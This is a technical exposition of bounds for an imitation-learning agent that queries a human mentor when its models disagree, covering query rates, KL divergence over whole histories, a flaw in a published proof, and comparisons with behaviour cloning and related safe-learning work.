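For an agent that has learned enough to ask rarely, the simple bound is almost the best possible bound that uses θ alone. At θ = 0.01, the worst-case divergence is 95% of the simple bound. In a typical case, the divergence may be much smaller. In the two-sided example, moving the rivals to 0.65 and 0.75 halves θ and cuts the divergence to about a quarter, from 0.004 to 0.001. The divergence stays near the bound as θ shrinks only if the models disagree about actions that the mentor rarely takes.

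Suppose the mentor takes an action one time in a hundred, and one model in the top set assigns that action zero probability. The agent then queries the mentor 1% of the time and takes the action only through those queries, so it takes the action one time in 10,000. The bound is nearly tight here, but the agent's error is that it takes a rare action too seldom. That seems fairly harmless unless the action is necessary, such as an occasional safety check.

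### When the true policy is missing

Everything above depends on line 1, which assumes the true policy is in the top set. The previous section gave the probability that it stays there. If it drops out, the agent can do things the mentor would never do, and θ may not reflect this.

Suppose the client insists on a star, so the mentor always answers yes. The agent has three models, and the designer has overestimated the prior weight on the true model and set α to 0.05.

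| Model's chance of yes | Prior weight | Weight ÷ combined weight | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1 | yes |
| 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 | yes |
| 1 (true) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

The lowest probabilities in the top set are 0.98 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no", so θ is 0.01. The divergence is infinite because the agent answers "no" 1% of the time. If Lemma 12 applied, the divergence would be below 0.01 nats. Over a hundred recommendations, the agent has about a 63% chance of losing the client.

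More experience doesn't fix this agent's problem. Each time it asks, the mentor says yes, which slightly favours the true model over the other two but also favours the 0.99 model over the 0.98 model. If the client tolerated an occasional no, the 0.98 model would leave the top set after 64 queries, when the true model's weight had risen to only about 2%. Only one model would then remain in the top set, so θ would be zero, and the agent would keep answering no 1% of the time without ever asking again.

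If α is 0.005 from the start, all three models are in the top set, so the lowest probability of "no" is zero and the agent never gives that answer. The divergence is zero and θ is 0.02. The safe agent asks twice as often as the unsafe one, so judging them by how rarely they ask would favor the unsafe one. A low query rate shows only that the models in the top set agree with each other. Evidence that they agree with the mentor has to come from the choice of models, their prior weights and α.

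Testing the models against the mentor's answers as a further check wouldn't catch the problem here. The 0.99 model gives a run of 64 yeses a probability of 0.53, so nothing looks wrong. The divergence from mentor to model is only about 0.01 nats, and once that model is alone in the top set, the agent matches it perfectly. But the agent can still be far from the mentor. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent and a mentor can each be as close as we like to the same model while the divergence from agent to mentor is infinite. Their proof uses the same kind of case, in which the model and the agent both take, with some small probability, an action that the mentor never takes. They add that training a model to imitate someone typically makes only the divergence from that person to the model small, which is the wrong direction for safety.

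This matters for any practical version that replaces the top set with an ensemble, a few separately trained models, because the models may all share a mistake. Cohen and colleagues think ensembles may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse ensembles without a strong argument that the members cover every relevantly different kind of model the evidence still supports.

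## Bounding how much the agent queries over its lifetime

The bounds so far are useful only if θ shrinks as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Their Theorem 1 adds up θ³ over every step the agent will ever take and limits the expected total:

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Here θₜ is the query probability at step t, and |A| is the number of available actions. The theorem requires realizability and a finite number of actions, but it doesn't require fairness or that the true policy stay in the top set. So an agent whose top set no longer contains the true policy will also query less and less, which is another reason not to treat rare queries as a sign of safety.

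If the true policy stays in the top set, θ equals the total gap between the agent's unaided behaviour and the mentor's. The agent's unaided behaviour therefore converges to the mentor's, and the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w).

### What a finite sum of cubes permits

If infinitely many non-negative numbers have a finite sum, they tend to zero, so θ tends to zero with probability 1. It may do so slowly. Suppose θ = t^−0.4 at step t. The cubes, t^−1.2, add up to about 5.6 over all time, but the queries add up as follows:

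| Steps so far | θ at that point | Expected queries so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 104 |
| 1 million | 0.0040 | 6,600 |
| 1 billion | 0.00025 | 419,000 |

This agent never stops asking. Its queries become rare, but their number grows without limit.

The decline doesn't have to be smooth either. A step with θ = 1 uses up one unit of s no matter when it happens. An agent could work alone for ten years because its models agreed about everything that came up, then query the mentor at every step for a week when something new arrived. A safe agent should do this, but it means the theorem gives no date after which the mentor can leave.

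We can turn the sum of cubes into a limit on the query rate. For a given sum of cubes, the sum of the θs is largest when θ is the same at every step. So over the first t steps, the expected share of steps with a query is at most the cube root of s/t. (The same inequality makes the bound on whole-history divergence grow as t^(2/3).) The query-rate limit falls below 100% only once t exceeds s, and it reaches 1% only when t is a million times s.

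### From good predictions to rare queries

The proof starts with a simpler problem that has no agent. A source produces a sequence of symbols, and a predictor sees every one. The source's true distribution is one of the predictor's models and has prior weight w.

The obvious predictor is the full Bayesian mixture, which averages all the models by posterior weight. The probability it gives to a whole sequence is a weighted sum that includes w times the true probability. So the true probability is at most 1/w times the mixture's, and the log of their ratio is at most ln(1/w), for a sequence of any length. That log is the sum of the one-step log ratios, so the expected one-step KL divergences from the truth to the mixture add up to at most ln(1/w) over all time. With the travel agency's 531,441 models, this bound is 13.2 nats.

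This bound doesn't carry over to θ, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent needs few queries. A mixture can give the right probability even when every model in it is wrong. If half the weight is on models that give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and half is on models that give it 0.1, the mixture gives 0.5, which may be exactly the true probability. θ depends on how far the individual models disagree, so the proof has to show that each model in the top set converges.

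It begins with a mixture of only the n heaviest models, but which models are heaviest changes as data arrive. Suppose n = 1 and there are two models with weight 1/2 each, one giving "yes" probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the next answer is yes, the first model will be heavier, with a score (prior weight times the probability of the data) of 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the answer is no, the second will be heavier, also with a score of 0.45. Dividing each score by the earlier score of 1/2 gives "probabilities" of 0.9 for yes and 0.9 for no. These sum to 1.8 because the model is chosen after the answer is known, which makes every answer look too likely.

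Cohen and colleagues show that this excess, 0.8 in the example, has an expected total of at most 1/w over all time. The top models' combined score is always at least w times the true probability of the data and never more than the full mixture's score, so it can't keep growing relative to a genuine probability. In the example, if one of the two models is true, the expected lifetime excess is 1, and the limit is 2. After correcting for the excess, they show that the expected squared errors of the top-n mixture add up to at most 6/w + 3, with 1/w replacing ln(1/w) at this step.

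Comparing two mixtures then bounds the error of a single model. The mixture of the top n models is the mixture of the top n − 1 with the nth model added. If both mixtures are close to the truth, the nth model must be too, unless its share is so small that its errors barely affect the mixture. For example, a model with a 10% share that is off by 0.10 shifts the mixture by only 0.01. Every share in the top set is at least α, so a model's error is at most 1/α times the two mixtures' combined error, and its squared error is at most 1/α² times the square of that combined error. The top set can hold up to 1/α models, so summing their squared errors adds another factor of 1/α, and the total is at most α⁻³(24/w + 12).

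These errors relate to θ because θ is the sum, over actions, of the true probability minus the lowest probability in the top set. The square of a sum of |A| numbers is at most |A| times the sum of their squares, which gives the factor |A|.

The predictor discussed so far sees every symbol, but the agent sees the mentor's choice only when it asks. The proof therefore treats the entire record of the run (who chose, what they did, what followed) as one long sequence. Every model of the mentor gives the same predictions about whether the agent will ask, what it will do alone and how the environment will respond, so errors can only come from predicting the mentor's action after a query. A query happens with probability θ, and the squared disagreement is then θ², so each step contributes θ × θ² = θ³.

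If the mentor answered at every step, the bound would be on the sum of squares. That would rule out θ = t^−0.4, since the sum of the squares, t^−0.8, is infinite. The actual bound is weaker because a nearly confident agent learns slowly. At θ = 0.01 it waits a hundred steps on average for its next answer, and the same small disagreement can persist throughout.

### The size of the constant

Here is s for a simple two-action problem and for three versions of the travel agency:

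| Setting | Actions | w | α | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-action problem | 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| Travel agency as run | 17 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Travel agency, α/w = 1% | 17 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10³¹ |
| The same, after raising w to 1/2 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 8.2 × 10⁹ |

In the top row, an agent that queried the mentor at every one of its first 4.8 trillion steps would satisfy the theorem. At one decision a second, those steps would take about 153,000 years. And α = 0.001 isn't especially cautious for this problem, because it allows up to a 10% chance that the true policy leaves the top set.

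The travel agency's agent made about 487 queries per run. Since θ³ never exceeds θ, the expected sum of θ³ can't exceed the expected number of queries, so the bound is too large by a factor of at least 10⁴⁷. Some of the excess arises because the proof allows for 1/α = 10¹⁴ models in the top set when only 531,441 exist. Correcting this would lower s to about 10⁴². Most of the rest comes from allowing every model in the set to have the smallest permitted share and the largest error that such a share could hide. In the travel agency, a wrong model differs from the truth by a fixed amount whenever the relevant client appears, so the evidence against it builds up quickly.

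The last two rows show why Cohen and colleagues call their bound effectively quartic in 1/w. For a fixed risk of losing the true policy, α has to shrink in proportion to w, so halving w makes s about sixteen times larger. Letting the mentor act alone at the start can raise w, which may greatly reduce s. If she raised w to 1/2 in the travel agency, s would fall by more than twenty orders of magnitude, although her choices during that period would count towards her workload.

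### How much of the cost is real

Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate. They found only a fairly roundabout way to prove any bound and are unsure whether they could have avoided the cube. They also don't know whether extra assumptions would give a better rate, or whether they missed a stronger result that needs none.

Some queries are unavoidable for this agent, as a version of the unfavourable pre-training case shows. Suppose there are a thousand models of equal weight, and each makes its predictions with probability 1. The true model always predicts yes. Each of the other 999 predicts no at one step and yes at every other, with the first predicting no at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. With α below w, every model stays in the top set until the mentor's answers contradict it. At each of the first 999 steps, one surviving model therefore predicts no while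 the others predict yes, so the lowest probability of each answer is zero and the agent has to query the mentor.

That makes 999 queries, or nearly 1/w. The full mixture would have a total loss of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, when predicting the same answers, because it gives most of its weight to yes at each step. An agent acting on the mixture would usually be right without querying the mentor. But if the mentor's policy were one of the other 999, the agent would probably do something at one step that she would never do. Cohen and colleagues' agent avoids this risk by querying her, which takes about 1/w queries rather than ln(1/w).

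Therefore, no proof can bound the agent's worst case much below 1/w. With α at a tenth of w, Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 4.8 × 10¹⁶ in this example. A better analysis might close much of the gap between that bound and 1/w.

### Asking fewer questions under other assumptions

Deciding when an expert's answer is worth requesting is an older problem, called *selective sampling*. Early formal work on this kind of imitation allowed the environment to be reset. Cohen and colleagues recount that Syed and Schapire's 2010 method needed on the order of T³/ε answers from the mentor to imitate her through an episode of T steps with error rate ε. In 2014, Judah and colleagues reduced this to the order of T ln(T³/ε) by choosing when to ask. For a hundred steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of answers from 100 million to about 1,800. Both methods assume that a deterministic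 policy describes the mentor well.

In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) allow the expert's answers to be noisy. Their learner keeps track of the models that still fit the expert's past answers reasonably well. It queries the expert when those models disagree by enough, relative to the *margin*, to change which action is likeliest. The margin is the gap in probability between the likeliest action and the runner-up.

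Suppose the learner has N models and the true margin never falls below ε. The number of queries is then at most on the order of

(eluder dimension) × ln N / ε²

however long the run lasts. The *eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of situations in which every one could still bring a surprise, because some model nearly matches the truth on all the earlier situations and departs from it on this one. For linear models with d parameters it is of order d. For an arbitrary list of N models it can be as high as N − 1, and the thousand models above reach that maximum.

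Sekhari and colleagues also prove that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable. They describe a class of √T models for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries in T rounds makes at least on the order of √T extra mistakes in some case. So the 1/w in the thousand-model example does not come only from taking the minimum over a top set.

Their learner can stop asking sooner than Cohen and colleagues' agent because it only has to find the expert's most likely action and can ignore how often she does something else. In the travel agency, such a learner would always ask for vegetarian options for client 2, who wants them only two-thirds of the time, and would soon lose the client.

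For imitation over many steps, Sekhari and colleagues divide the run into episodes of H steps. They assume that the expert is confident in the states her own best policy would visit, but she may be unsure in states the learner reaches by mistake. They think this suits a human driver, who can be confident on a normal road and uncertain in an emergency. They also show that a learner that can't query a noisy expert, and has only recordings of her behaviour, can need on the order of 2^H recordings, about a billion for thirty steps. On Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their algorithm performed as well as methods that don't choose their queries, with significantly fewer queries.

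*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model systems that classify each incoming item either by calling a costly expert or by guessing without feedback. As in most selective sampling, a wrong guess doesn't affect what arrives next. In Sekhari and colleagues' imitation setting, a wrong guess can ruin the current episode, but the agent then starts a new one.

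### When the worst mentor depends on the length of the run

Theorem 1 can seem to contradict Plaut and colleagues' finding that rare queries make a catastrophe almost certain in the worst case. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities over the T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, only what the mentor does when asked. Regret is the log of the mentor's chance of survival minus the log of the agent's.

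In these terms, worst-case regret grows without limit as T increases if the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

The proof places the inputs at random on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, chosen independently of the other sections. The other action is riskiest in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges. If there are more sections than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them.

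Suppose the run lasts T = 100 million steps, the agent queries the mentor 10,000 times, and the line is cut into a million sections. The agent has asked in at most 1% of the sections, so it guesses wrongly about 50 million times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 4 million, the agent's regret is 12.5 and its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The one-in-4-million risk follows from the number of sections if the danger rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. More sections would make each mistake less dangerous, but the agent would learn less from each query. Plaut and colleagues balance the two by setting the number of sections to the square root of the product of T and the number of queries.

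Cohen and colleagues' agent would survive this problem by asking more. With a sufficiently small α, it would ask once in every section, about a million times in all, and then act alone. This total is finite, as Theorem 1 requires. But a longer run can have a worse mentor, with more sections, for whom the same agent would ask more often. Theorem 1 applies to an infinite run with a fixed mentor, and therefore a fixed w, whereas Plaut and colleagues first fix the length of the run and then choose the worst mentor for it.

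With a million sections, there are 2^1,000,000 possible mentors. If the agent considers them equally likely, w is 2^−1,000,000, and s is so large that Theorem 1 puts no useful limit on querying in a run of 100 million steps. As the number of sections grows, w goes to zero and s goes to infinity, so no single value of s covers every mentor in the construction.

Both the regret and the query rate can go to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of answers. In the construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it has no limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary chooses each input exactly, their guarantee requires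 a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure for learning from inputs chosen this way.

Their algorithm weights a set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random with a small fixed probability, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever the current input is far from every input on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This second rule limits how dangerous a mistake can be, because they assume that the mentor's choices carry over to similar situations. They prove that without this assumption, catastrophe can be unavoidable even when the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are well spread. The assumption lets their agent make some mistakes that Cohen and colleagues' agent would avoid by asking.

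These guarantees also take effect slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, the query bound is about 100,000 for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10. For n = 10, the bound on the query rate doesn't fall to 1% until T is around 10⁸⁴. Theorem 1 has a better exponent, with queries growing as t^(2/3) for any inputs, but a much worse constant. Both are upper bounds, and an actual agent may query far less.

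Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions affect later states and it cannot restart, while still querying less and less often. The preprint *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their sense also earns high reward in a Markov decision process, a standard model of such a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The published version (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than the length of the run, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. As in Theorem 1, the total number of queries may still grow forever.

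## Adding the steps up to a bound on whole histories

As long as the true policy is in the top set, θ limits how far the agent can diverge from the mentor at a single step. But each action affects what happens next, so a small early difference can lead to a very different year at the travel agency. Adding up the one-step bounds gives a limit on the divergence over the whole history.

### The chain rule, and why fairness matters

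The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging that sum over the histories that the agent's run produces gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

whole-history divergence up to time t = Σₖ E[ divergence at step k, given the history before it ]

Suppose that on the first night the agent answers yes or no with equal probability, while the mentor would answer yes two-thirds of the time. The agent's divergence that night is 0.059 nats. After a yes, it copies her perfectly on the second night. After a no, its second-night divergence is 0.405 nats. The total is 0.059 + ½ × 0.405, or about 0.26 nats. The second term has weight ½ because the agent says no half the time, although the mentor would do so only a third of the time.

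*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) applies the same rule to models that predict text one symbol at a time. It measures the divergence from the source of the text to the model, which averages over text that the source produces. The divergence from agent to mentor instead averages over situations that the agent gets itself into, including some the mentor would rarely reach. This is not a problem here, because the one-step bound holds for every history in which the true policy is in the top set.

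Each step contains an action and an observation. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the mentor takes it with probability d(a), and the environment then produces observation o with probability μ(o), the log ratio for the step is

ln( p(a) μ(o) / ( d(a) μ(o) ) ) = ln( p(a) / d(a) )

The environment's terms cancel, however complicated the world is, as long as μ(o) is the same in both runs. Cohen and colleagues assume fairness to ensure this. Without that assumption, a client might recognise messages written by a program and quit over one in ten of them, but never quit over the same messages from the mentor. Even an agent that copied the mentor's choices perfectly would then have an infinite whole-history divergence.

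The mentor also has to be fair, meaning her answers can't depend on who made the earlier choices. If she becomes careless because the agent now handles most of the work, the policy the agent queries is no longer the one she would follow acting alone.

### The number of queries limits the total

The one-step divergence is at most θ, so by the chain rule the total divergence is at most the expected sum of θ over all steps. This sum equals the expected number of queries, since the agent queries with probability θ at each step. As long as the true policy stays in the top set, the divergence over the whole run, measured in nats, is therefore at most the expected number of queries.

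The previous section limited the expected share of steps with a query to the cube root of s/t, which follows from the bound on the sum of θ³ by Jensen's inequality (the cube of an average is at most the average of the cubes). Multiplying by t gives

expected queries in t steps ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)

Theorem 4 in the imitation paper is the resulting bound on whole histories. Let E be the event that the true policy is in the top set at every step, forever. If the environment and the mentor are fair and α < w, the theorem states that

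KL( agent's history given E ‖ mentor's history given E ) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² + ln( 1 / (1 − α/w) )

where both histories cover the first t steps and leave out who chose each action. The terms containing α/w are corrections for the chance that E fails. If α/w is 1%, they raise the bound by about 2% and then add 0.01 nats.

### A gap in the published proof

The theorem conditions both runs on E, but whether E holds depends on who chose the actions, because the agent updates its weights only when the mentor chooses. The same actions can therefore keep the true policy in the top set in one run and remove it in the other. Step (a) of the proof's Inequality 58 doesn't account for this, since it takes E to be certain in the mentor's run for any history compatible with E in the agent's run.

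The step fails in a small example. The mentor goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. The agent gives equal prior weight to two models, the true one and a rival that gives left probability 0.9, and α is 0.1. The example uses the history "left, left, left, left".

- In the mentor's run, she makes all four choices, so all four count as evidence. The true model's weight falls to 0.087, which is below α, and it leaves the top set. Given E, this history has probability zero.
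- In the agent's run, the agent can go left four times without asking, which happens with probability 1/16. The weights don't change, and the true model still has at least an 80% chance of staying in the top set forever. Given E, this history has a positive probability.

The divergence between the conditioned runs is therefore infinite, but the formula in Theorem 4 gives about 194 nats for these four steps, so the theorem is false as stated. A different way of handling the runs in which E fails gives a bound of the same size.

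### A derivation that avoids the gap

The following argument is worked out here and is not in the imitation paper. It compares the agent's run with a version of the mentor's run that includes the same random decisions about whether to query.

1. Let the mentor choose every action. At each step, also compute θ as the agent would and flip a coin that comes up "query" with probability θ. The weights are updated only on "query" steps. Because the mentor and the environment are fair, they ignore the coin, so the actions and observations have the same distribution as in her ordinary run.
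2. Compare this with the agent's run, keeping the record of queries in both. When the coin says "query", the mentor's policy chooses the action in both runs, so nothing is added to the divergence.
3. The agent takes action a without a query with probability i(a). In the mentor's run, the corresponding probability is (1 − θ)d(a). While the true policy is in the top set, i(a) ≤ d(a), so the ratio is at most 1/(1 − θ). The agent acts without a query with total probability 1 − θ, so the step adds at most (1 − θ) ln(1/(1 − θ)), which is never more than θ.
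4. By the chain rule, the total is at most the expected sum of θ.
5. Now drop the record of queries from both runs. This merges outcomes that differ only in who chose, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence.

With the agents from the earlier comparison, both of which have θ = 0.2, the record makes this much difference at a single step:

| | With the query record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
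| Rival on one side | 0.179 | 0.111 |
| Rivals on both sides | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Limit from step 3 | 0.179 | 0.179 |

The argument still has to deal with runs in which the true policy leaves the top set. Imagine a *guarded agent* that behaves exactly like the real one until that happens and then lets the mentor make every later choice. Nobody could build it, since nobody knows which model is true, but it is well defined mathematically. After the handover it adds nothing to the divergence, and before the handover the real agent queries just as often. So

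KL( guarded agent's history ‖ mentor's history ) ≤ real agent's expected queries in t steps ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3)

The real and guarded agents differ only if the true policy leaves the top set, which happens with probability at most α/w. Replacing one agent with the other therefore changes the probability of any event by at most α/w.

This version needs neither the conditioning on E nor the correction terms in Theorem 4. It also counts the two kinds of failure separately. Small differences between the models add up as divergence, while losing the true policy adds a fixed amount of probability. Losing the true policy can't be included in the divergence because the divergence may then be infinite.

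### Divergence per step and in total

Dividing the bound by t gives an average of at most the cube root of s/t per step, which tends to zero. The total bound keeps growing, though:

| Steps | Bound on the total (nats) | Bound per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| s | s | 1 |
| 1,000 × s | 100 × s | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 × s | 10,000 × s | 0.01 |

The divergence itself can grow, not just the upper bound on it, as an example shows. Suppose the mentor performs an optional check at step t with probability 0.1 × t^(−0.6), so she does it less and less often. A rival model, with the same prior weight as the true one, assigns the check zero probability at every step. The agent then never performs the check on its own, and at each step it queries with a probability equal to the mentor's probability of performing the check.

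The agent can rule out the rival only by querying at a step when the mentor performs the check. The probability of this at step t is 0.01 × t^(−1.2), and these probabilities add up to about 0.056 over all time, so the agent has roughly a 94% chance of never learning that the rival is wrong. The whole-history divergence is about 60 nats after a million steps and 940 after a billion, and it grows without bound even though the divergence per step tends to zero.

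This divergence comes from the agent omitting the check. Over a billion steps, the mentor would perform it about 1,000 times, while the agent would probably never do so.

### When the bound is informative

The formula s^(1/3) t^(2/3) improves on the trivial limit of one nat per step only once t exceeds s, which takes 4.8 trillion steps in the two-action problem from the previous section.

A fairer comparison is with the limit of about 0.14 nats from Binette's inequality, and it makes the wait longer. While the true policy is in the top set, this limit also applies to each step of the whole-history total, because KL divergence is convex and so averaging over the possible query records can't increase it. The formula is therefore useful only once it falls below 0.14 nats per step, which takes about 400 × s steps. In the two-action problem, at one decision a second, that is about 60 million years.

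For the travel agency's 32,768 steps, the three limits are:

| Limit on the whole-history divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| s^(1/3) t^(2/3) | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.14 nats per step | about 4,500 |
| Average number of queries observed | about 487 |

The observed count is by far the best of the three, so a designer who can run the agent several times should probably count its queries instead of using the formula. The count only estimates the expected number of queries, and it limits the divergence only if the true policy stays in the top set.

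Even 487 nats is a loose limit, since a client quits at a factor of 100, whose natural logarithm is only 4.6. The bound therefore doesn't explain why no client quit in the 20 runs. The actual divergence was probably far smaller than the bound, since at step 1,000 it was about 0.01 nats for client 2, when θ allowed 0.49.

### How errors compound when the world restarts

In worlds that restart, the simplest imitation method is *behaviour cloning*, in which a program learns to predict the mentor's actions from recordings and then acts alone. According to Cohen and colleagues, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that if the predictions are wrong with probability ε in situations the mentor reaches, the bound on the imitator's errors over an episode of T steps is T²ε.

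The bound has a T² because a mistake can take the imitator into situations the recordings don't cover. Suppose T is 100, ε is 0.001, and the imitator gets everything wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at the start leads to about 100 errors and one halfway through leads to about 50, so the expected total is about 5, compared with a bound T²ε of 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected total would be 0.1.

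Ross and Bagnell reduced the bound to Tε by training the imitator differently, for environments where it can approximately recover from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) then introduced DAgger, in which the learner acts, the mentor labels the situations it reaches with what she would have done, and the learner retrains on those labels.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure recovery by how much total reward a single wrong action can lose if the mentor makes every later choice. If that loss is small, DAgger's bound grows linearly with the length of the episode. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, the bound grows quadratically, as it does for behaviour cloning.

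DAgger's learner has to make mistakes to learn how the mentor would correct them, which is acceptable only if the world restarts. When Cohen and colleagues' agent queries, the mentor's action takes effect instead of the agent's. If the agent ends up somewhere unfamiliar and its models disagree there, θ rises and the mentor makes more of the choices. The chain rule already includes those steps, so the total is the sum of θ, with no extra factor of T and no assumption that mistakes are recoverable.

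### Comparing whole episodes directly

Foster and colleagues found that the error of behaviour cloning doesn't always grow quadratically with episode length. They train the imitator by choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest total log probability. This fits the distribution of whole episodes, so they can bound the distance between episode distributions without first bounding the error at each step.

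Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over outcomes of (√P − √Q)², which runs from 0 to 2. If the mentor's policy is one of N candidates and the imitator has n recorded episodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance is at most

2 ln(N/δ) / n

The length of the episode doesn't appear. For 531,441 candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.036.

For a deterministic mentor, this leads to a bound on lost reward through the probability that the imitator and the mentor ever choose differently during an episode. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. An imitator that rarely disagrees with the mentor in her episodes therefore rarely departs from her choices in its own. The lost reward is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, multiplied by the largest possible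 total reward. If each step can earn up to one unit, this bound grows linearly with the length of the episode for a given distance.

The problem is harder when the mentor chooses randomly, as the travel agent does. Foster and colleagues prove that, for such a mentor, the number of episodes needed can grow with the square of their length when each step has its own reward, and that querying the mentor doesn't help in the worst case.

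Foster and colleagues tested the theory with imitators that shared the mentor's neural-network design, so that the mentor's policy was among the candidates. On a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes didn't noticeably worsen the imitator's performance relative to the mentor's. But on a task of closing brackets in the right order, performance got worse with length. They attribute this to the mentor's policy becoming more complex as the sequences got longer.

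Neither the result nor the experiments cover a world that never resets, where there is at most one episode to learn from. With n = 1, the bound in the example is about 36, far above the maximum of 2.

The Hellinger distance also constrains behavior less than the agent-to-mentor KL divergence does. A squared distance of 0.036 allows up to about a 3.6% chance per episode of something the mentor would never do, whereas the guarded agent never does such things. Lowering that 3.6% limit below one in a million would take about 36 million recorded episodes.

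### When the mentor is not among the models

Most of these results assume realizability, meaning that the mentor is among the candidates, and recent work suggests that errors compound mainly when this assumption fails. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning got markedly worse as episodes got longer, while DAgger suffered less. The paper contrasts this with Foster and colleagues' experiments, where the assumption held and length had a weak effect, and concludes that a mismatch between the mentor and the candidates may matter more than a shortage of recordings.

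Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a theoretical reason. When the mentor's policy is outside the set of candidates, a learner can at best do nearly as well as the closest candidate. With error measured by squared Hellinger distance, training on log probabilities can do worse than this by a factor proportional to the length of the episode. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same problem in the worst case. Another method avoids it in principle but is computationally impractical. For one simple class of sequence models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

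Xu and colleagues argue that this factor comes from the choice of distance. The chain rule is exact for KL divergence, but squared Hellinger distance satisfies only an approximate version that can lose a factor equal to the length. They show that with KL divergence, the learner gets within a constant factor of the best candidate at any length. The error from limited data still grows linearly with length, which they prove is unavoidable.

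The constant factor offers limited reassurance because the best candidate's own error usually grows with length. If that candidate is off by 0.001 nats at every step, it is off by 1 nat after 1,000 steps and 10 after 10,000. Xu and colleagues also assume a limit on how much any candidate can underestimate the probability of something the source does. This assumption helps only with the divergence from source to model and doesn't keep the agent-to-mentor divergence finite. Cohen and colleagues leave for future work the case in which a model is only approximately right.

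Access to the mentor doesn't remove the problem either. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies learners that can query her about the situations they reach, in a world that restarts. Li and Zhang construct a case in which a learner that picks one candidate policy for each round keeps doing much worse than the best candidate in hindsight, however many rounds it gets. The situations it faces depend on the policy it picks, so every choice leads to situations that the chosen policy handles badly. Li and Zhang avoid this by letting the learner draw a new candidate at random at every step of the episode.

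Errors can compound more severely when a robot chooses from a continuous range of movements. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a small prediction error can grow as 2^H over H steps. It studies action chunking, in which the robot commits to several movements at a time, and proves that predicting the mentor's actions from earlier states reduces the growth.

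When there are infinitely many available actions, Cohen and colleagues' formula for s gives no finite limit, since it is proportional to the number of actions. The bound by the expected number of queries still holds, because its derivation works for any number of actions, but the agent may have to query very often. If two models predict steering angles that differ by a hundredth of a degree, and each is certain of its prediction, they have no action in common. The agent then queries the mentor with probability 1, even though either angle might have been safe.

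## Turning the divergence bound into a bound on disasters

A designer mostly wants to know how likely the agent is to cause a particular disaster, which a divergence in nats doesn't directly measure. Let p be the probability of some event when the mentor makes every choice, and P its probability when the agent runs. The event can be anything determined by the first t steps, such as client 2 quitting within a year. First suppose the agent is the guarded one from the previous section, which permanently hands control to the mentor if the true policy ever leaves the top set. Its whole-history divergence K is at most its expected number of queries.

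### From nats to probabilities

Sort all possible histories into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so

P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The parts that involve only P, which are P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P), never add up to less than −ln 2. The term −(1 − P) ln(1 − p) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains is P ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

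P ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

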